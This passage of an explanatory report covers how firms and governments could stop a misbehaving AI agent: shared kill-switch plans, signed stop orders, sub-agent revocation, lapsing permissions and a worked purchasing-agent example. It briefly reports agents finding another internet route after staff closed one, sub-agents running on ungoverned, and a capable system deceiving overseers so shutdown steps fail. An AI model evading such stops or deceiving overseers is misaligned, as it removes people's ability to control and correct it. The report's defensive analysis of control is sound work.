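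Unlike gas in a pipe, an agent can also look for a way around a barrier. OpenAI's agents found another route to the internet after staff had closed one, and the attackers behind Triton targeted the safety system itself. A stop for a capable agent therefore needs protection from the agent as well as from breakdowns.

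## Proposed arrangements for sharing the stop

No agent that runs across several firms appears to have anything like a chemical plant's shutdown system. Lawyers, engineers and policy researchers have proposed ways to build one, but they disagree about who should have the power to stop an agent and how much stopping it can achieve. One person may hold several of these overlapping positions.

### A stop at every site, under one plan

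Perez argues that the law should require whoever controls any of the six sites where an agent can be halted to maintain a working stop there and use it when ordered. Everyone needed to carry out a stop would also agree on a binding plan before deployment. In *AI Kill Switches* (2026), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji likewise describe possible kill switches at each layer of the technology behind an AI system.

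The best argument for this position is that most stops are partial. Only the marketplace can cancel an order it has accepted, so if it has no quick way to do that, improving the developer's switch doesn't help with that order. It is also better to establish who can do what before an emergency.

The response to the Conficker worm shows how much firms can do without a binding plan. Infected computers looked for new instructions each day at web addresses that the worm calculated from the date. Defenders could calculate the same addresses and ask the responsible registries to block them in advance. Early versions used 250 addresses a day, but a version that appeared in March 2009 was set to use 50,000 a day from April, spread over more than 100 top-level domains, so the defenders needed help from registries around the world. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, brought the participants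 together.

The group largely kept Conficker's authors from controlling the infected computers, but millions of computers stayed infected. It couldn't compel its members because, according to a participant quoted by Perez, they would have quit. Conficker was a favourable case for voluntary cooperation because the members had a common enemy, few of them lost revenue by helping, and the worm's code gave them weeks of notice. A marketplace that earns commission on an agent's orders has less reason to help stop the agent, and it may have only minutes to do so.

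The main objection to letting every party stop the agent is that it creates more opportunities for mistakes and impersonation. Perez answers that a party can have the ability to stop the agent without the authority to decide when. If the cloud host, the developer and the marketplace only carry out the furniture maker's orders, an attacker could use any of only ten employees' accounts to stop the agent, rather than any of forty. But the other firms' vigilance is then wasted unless they may act on their own when the furniture maker doesn't respond.

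### One accountable party

Another approach gives one party, usually the deployer, the authority to stop the agent and requires the others to assist. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of this in which each agent would be registered and tied to one or more identified legal persons, whose contracts would set out what the agent may do and what ends its authority. American stockbrokers are already responsible for their customers' orders.

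A single responsible party can stop the agent without waiting for anyone else or resolving a disagreement. The furniture maker also knows what its agent is for, and it bears much of the harm if the agent is stopped needlessly or isn't stopped when it should be.

However, the deployer may be unable to see or stop the problem. Perez notes that deployers cannot inspect the model and depend on its provider's account. A small company's office may also be closed when the problem starts. Defenders of this position can reply that assistance includes warning the deployer and taking over after a deadline. With that addition, the position differs little from a joint plan with a named leader, and it is better than relying on the deployer alone.

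### A public order

A public authority could instead order the halt and leave firms to carry it out, as H.R. 9917 proposes. Perez would extend such orders to cloud hosts, model-hosting services and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. An agency could use the power only to avert serious and imminent harm. Each order would identify the activity to stop, give reasons and state the conditions for resuming. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary.

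A government can bind firms that have no contract with each other, and it doesn't lose a customer by stopping an agent. Cloud hosts are useful enforcers because they can shut down a program that the model's developer doesn't control. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) suggests that auditors could check whether a host runs only agents that have passed certain safety standards. The paper warns that this could fail if many users modify and deploy their own agents.

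Critics doubt that officials would know enough or act fast enough. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system quickly. If firms refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. They add that current proposals focus on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. A national order may also fail to reach a model served from abroad. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported that the British government had rejected calls for a kill switch.

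In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan thinks private firms are well placed to build most of the systems that agents need, though he sees some roles for government. His earlier paper with colleagues gives a reason for one such role: firms may hesitate to offer controls that limit profitable activity. A public order therefore makes most sense as a backstop for severe harm that firms can't or won't stop, and officials don't need to be involved in minor errors.

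### Limits and delays instead of switches

Some people would put less effort into stopping agents and more into restricting what they can do. *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* (Smith, 2026) argues for containment. Perez also supports delaying when certain actions become final. A bank could hold a transfer before settlement, and a company could keep deleted files recoverable.

A limit works even if nobody notices the problem, and a delay means that a late stop can still prevent some of the harm. Suppose a faulty agent orders $24,000 of hinges an hour and the company takes three hours to stop it. Without a delay, the company has bought $72,000 of hinges. If the company can cancel any order within two hours of placing it, only the first hour's orders are final, so the loss is at most $24,000. If the company stops the agent within two hours, it can cancel everything.

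The objection is that someone has to foresee the harm to set the limit, and that delays slow useful work. A two-hour delay hardly matters for hinges but would ruin an agent that bids in auctions. Perez would delay only actions whose potential harm justifies it, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

Chan and colleagues warn that developers and users may supervise agents less if someone else pays to undo the agents' mistakes, and suggest insurance premiums or deductibles as a remedy. Limits and delays greatly reduce the harm from a slow or imperfect stop, but someone still has to halt the agent before the delay runs out.

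### What each mechanism improves and worsens

Any of these positions would need practical rules. Each rule reduces one kind of failure and can aggravate another.

| Mechanism | Failure it reduces | Failure it can worsen |
|---|---|---|
| A named first responder with deadlines | Waiting | False stops, if silence leads to a halt |
| Narrow stops before broad ones | False stops | Partial stops, while the parties try measures that are too weak |
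| Authenticated orders | False stops by impostors, and conflict over whose order counts | Waiting, if the right person can't sign |
| Revocation that reaches sub-agents | Partial stops | False stops of sub-agents that others also use |
| Permission that lapses | Waiting | False stops, if the renewal system fails |
| Confirmation of a halt | Partial stops | False stops, if an unclear answer leads to a broader halt |
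| Restart rules | Conflict | False stops, which may last longer |

### Deadlines and narrow stops

When a plan names a first responder and a backup, the first responder's time limit should start when the alert is sent, not when someone reads it, because alerts can go unread. OpenAI's warning to Services Australia, for example, went unread for almost 36 hours.

The right deadline depends on how fast the damage grows. If it grows by $24,000 an hour, a ten-minute wait costs $4,000 when the alarm is real. If a false stop costs $10,000 and a phone call would reliably establish within ten minutes whether the alarm is real, waiting is worthwhile unless the alarm is more than 71% likely to be real. If the orders can still be cancelled, waiting costs almost nothing.

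When the deadline passes without a response, the backup should use the narrowest stop that contains the harm. Chan and colleagues propose two tools that would help. An agent ID would identify a particular agent and could link it to any sub-agents it creates. An agent channel would separate agents' traffic from people's, so a marketplace could close the channel and still let staff sign in. Closing the channel would stop only the agents that use it, and an agent able to use the ordinary website might not.

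Colgan and colleagues arrange responses to a runaway system in escalating steps: monitoring it, cutting off its credentials or network connection, shutting down the model, closing the data centre, and finally forcing a network disconnection and cutting the power. If each step takes 20 minutes to try and check, the data centre operator acts 40 minutes after someone first revokes a credential. The parties could save time by warning the operator at the start. They should skip steps against an attacker or an agent that resists because, as Colgan and colleagues point out, a capable system could make several steps fail together, for example by deceiving the people in charge.

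### Whose order counts

Anyone who receives a stop order needs to know that it is genuine and that the sender is authorized to give that particular order. Perez would require checks for both, and would keep those checks and the means of enforcement outside the agent's control.

A digital signature can provide the first check on a stop order. The order would name the agent, the action required and an expiry time, and carry a unique number. The sender signs it with a secret key. The recipient verifies the signature, checks that this sender may order this action, and rejects any number it has already seen, so that an attacker can't resend an old order. If the order passes these checks, the recipient carries it out and returns a signed receipt. The keys must not be stored on the agent's server, where one intrusion could compromise both the agent and the means of stopping it. The plan also needs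 a backup signer in case the first one is asleep or has lost the key.

Genuine orders can still conflict, as when the furniture maker wants its agent to continue and the marketplace wants it to stop. A workable rule would let either party pause activity on its own systems for two hours, even if the other objects. The pause would then lapse unless the furniture maker agreed to extend it or a public authority ordered an extension. A lawful public order would override the contracts.

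That rule would be dangerous for a hospital's scheduling agent, where even a short pause could harm patients. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption. A hospital that could schedule urgent cases by hand would have less reason to resist a stop.

### Cutting off sub-agents

An agent may divide a task among sub-agents, which can keep running after it stops. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which someone terminates a supervising agent but its sub-agents continue "invisibly and ungoverned". It recommends giving each sub-agent narrower permissions than its parent and rechecking the sub-agent's authority at every privileged action.

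Suppose the purchasing agent creates one sub-agent to compare prices and another to place orders. Each gets a credential derived from the purchasing agent's, and the marketplace checks the sub-agent's credential and the purchasing agent's before every action. The furniture maker can then cut off both sub-agents by revoking only the purchasing agent's credential. Blycha and colleagues use this kind of cascade in their design. It works only at services that perform the check, and a sub-agent with an independent password would keep its access.

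A cascade can also stop sub-agents that are still needed. If a delivery-tracking sub-agent serves both purchasing and customer service, revoking everything connected to purchasing leaves customers without updates. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, would let such a sub-agent continue only after the system had switched it to customer service's authority and recorded the change. Otherwise it could keep using purchasing's revoked authority while appearing to act for customer service.

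Ending an agent's permission doesn't necessarily end the company's obligations. Blycha and colleagues explain that, at common law, a principal who has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound to someone who deals with it in good faith and hasn't heard that its authority has ended. The furniture maker might have to pay for an order the agent placed after losing its permission. Notifying sellers promptly limits this risk.

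### Permission that lapses

Most stops require someone to act, but an agent whose permission expires unless renewed will stop if no one renews it. Zhu and Wang note that expiring credentials limit how long an agent keeps its authority after losing contact with its controller.

If a permission lasts 15 minutes and a server renews it every five, the permission can survive two missed renewals and lapses 10 to 15 minutes after the server fails. An eight-hour outage like Railway's would therefore halt every agent that depended on the affected server. A longer permission would cause fewer false stops but leave a cut-off agent running longer.

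Automatic renewal protects only against lost contact. If the server renews the permission without checking what the agent is doing, a faulty agent can keep working indefinitely. Perez similarly argues that the value, as a control, of proposed processors that need periodic permission to run depends on who decides whether to renew that permission and on what evidence.

### Checking that everything has halted

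A stop button may not stop everything an agent is doing. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents. Five let a person approve an action before it happens, but in all five, pausing one action for approval did not stop another that the agent had started in the same step. An agent could send a payment while the operator was still deciding whether to allow a related one.

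Khan then ran real models on unmodified frameworks, and an action got past the stop in 215 of 1,200 runs (18%). In more ordinary customer-service tasks, the fault did not appear because the models made their changes one at a time, so the 18% is not an estimate of how often stops fail in everyday use.

Stopping a group of agents is harder still. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls in various frameworks. A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, has no command to cancel all tasks. An operator must list the tasks and cancel each one, and the protocol does not guarantee that a cancellation will succeed. The CrewAI framework has no stop or cancel command, only limits on time and the number of steps.

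Even a correctly delivered order may not take effect. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) set up eight gateways, the checkpoints between agents and their tools, and two receivers that each passed revocations on to four gateways. The researchers cut one receiver's connection to its gateways, then revoked the agents' permission. Both receivers confirmed that they had stored the revocation, but 112 of 225 later requests still went through. The result was the same in all 30 repetitions and when the researchers rebuilt the system on separate servers.

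The experiment shows that a receipt is not evidence that the agent has stopped. It doesn't show how often revocations fail, because the researchers had routed those 112 requests through the disconnected gateways. Another test used a live agent that could choose its next step after each result. Over 20 runs with the faulty revocation, it made 145 changes to files and databases after the cut-off, compared with none when the revocation reached every gateway.

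A better check is to try the revoked permission at every gateway and then inspect the accounts and databases for new changes. Zhu and Wang would report one of three results: halted, not halted or indeterminate. If a marketplace doesn't answer, the result is indeterminate however long the company waits. The furniture maker should treat the agent as possibly running, but it doesn't have to shut down everything the marketplace does for it. It could first phone the marketplace and ask for a list of open orders.

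### Restarting

When several people are repairing a factory machine, each puts a personal padlock on its power switch, and nobody can turn the machine on until every worker has removed their own. This rule would have prevented the mistaken pump restart on the Piper Alpha oil platform. Under the same rule for an agent, each party that stopped it would record a reason and lift only its own hold.

If every party must finish its review before work resumes, the slowest one can delay the restart. If four firms each have an independent 90% chance of finishing within an hour, all four finish in time only 66% of the time. Holds should therefore expire unless the party that placed them gives a current reason to continue. The company could also restart the agent under tighter limits and relax them as the agent proves reliable.

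### Products on sale

NVIDIA announced its Open Agent Safety Platform in September 2026. According to Blycha and colleagues, its OpenShell software runs each agent in a restricted environment called a sandbox and invalidates the old credentials by issuing new ones when the sandbox restarts. NVIDIA says that Sentry, a companion hardware design, can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. Sentry monitors the agent from separate hardware, so an agent that took over its own server would not automatically control Sentry.

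These are the maker's claims about what the product does, not measurements of harm prevented. A quarantine also depends on someone drawing the boundary correctly. For example, an agent can order too many hinges from an approved marketplace without ever leaving its boundary.

Khan offers a free alternative called SoundGate, a separate program that must approve each action before it takes effect. In his tests, it blocked every failure he had found and added about a thousandth of a second per action. The guarantee holds only if every action passes through SoundGate, so it couldn't stop the furniture maker's agent from emailing suppliers by another route.

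### A plan for the purchasing agent

Before putting its agent to work, the furniture maker could agree on the following arrangements with the other three firms:

- The marketplace gives the agent its own sign-in, with one permission to buy and another to view and cancel orders.
- It holds the agent's orders for two hours before sending them to sellers, and accepts at most $20,000 of them a day.
- The permission to buy lapses after 15 minutes unless the furniture maker's own server renews it.
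- The furniture maker's purchasing manager responds first and its operations manager second. The marketplace's fraud desk takes over if neither answers.
- The on-call engineers at the developer and the cloud host carry out signed orders from either manager.

One morning, the marketplace changes the format of its order confirmations. The agent misreads each confirmation as an error and resubmits its $2,000 order for 2,000 hinges every five minutes.

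| Time | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Agent program | It submits the first order |
| 09:10 | Marketplace's software | It detects a third identical order and alerts the purchasing manager, with copies to the other firms |
| 09:20 | Marketplace's software | It has no reply, so it calls the operations manager |
| 09:29 | Fraud desk | It still has no reply and suspends the agent's permission to buy for two hours |
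| 09:35 | Operations manager | She calls back, takes charge, and orders the host to stop the program and the developer to refuse its requests |
| 09:45 | Host and developer | The host confirms that no copy is running and that automatic restart is off; the developer confirms that requests have ended |
| 09:55 | Operations manager | She tests the agent's permission to buy, which fails, and checks its orders and sent emails |
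| 10:10 | Operations manager | She cancels five of the six orders and keeps the one the company needs |
| 11:15 | Operations manager | The fault is still unexplained, so she extends the suspension until the end of the day |
| 15:00 | All four firms | An engineer has fixed the program, each firm lifts its own hold, and the agent restarts with a $4,000 daily limit |

The company cancels all the surplus before 11:00, when the first order would have become final. Without the plan, the limit or the delay, a fault that nobody noticed until 17:00 would have produced 96 orders worth $192,000. If everyone had ignored the alerts, the daily limit would have blocked the eleventh order at 09:50.

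The lapsing permission doesn't help here, because the furniture maker's server is working normally and keeps renewing it. It would help if the operations manager couldn't reach the marketplace, because she could switch off the renewals and the agent would lose its permission to buy within 15 minutes.

Under the same plan, a false alarm causes little disruption. If the company did need several identical batches, the purchasing manager could say so at 09:12 and the orders would continue.

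A small furniture maker could hardly negotiate all this with a global cloud host. The firms would have to offer it as a standard service, and each has little reason to build its part before the others do. Chan and colleagues expect such network effects to be crucial wherever agent infrastructure depends on several parties. The furniture maker could start with a separate sign-in, a spending limit and a delay, which it and the marketplace can set up without the other firms and which would provide most of the protection in this example.

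### Joint drills

A plan that looks complete may list an old phone number or omit a gateway. The firms could check it by stopping a running agent together, but none appears to have published the results of such a drill.

The nearest equivalents are discussion exercises. In June 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA held a four-hour exercise for more than 50 experts at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir also took part. Participants practised sharing information about an incident that CISA did not disclose. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* says a second exercise tested a draft guide to collaborating on AI security incidents. Better information sharing would have helped OpenAI and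 Hugging Face make the connection sooner, but neither exercise tested whether anyone could halt an agent.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants were asked to advise the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent. Firms could have the same disagreement, so a joint plan should let them contain an agent before they know who is behind it, as Hugging Face did. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading developers are also making their own preparations by running scenarios of a runaway AI.

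In a drill, the firms could let the purchasing agent place a small, cancellable order and then send the alert without warning the staff on duty. They would record how long the first responder took, when the last gateway began refusing requests, and whether any action got through in between. They would also have to restart the agent, since that is when forgotten holds are discovered. A few successful drills would not prove much, because a plan that fails 30% of the time would still pass four quarterly drills in a row about 24% of the time.
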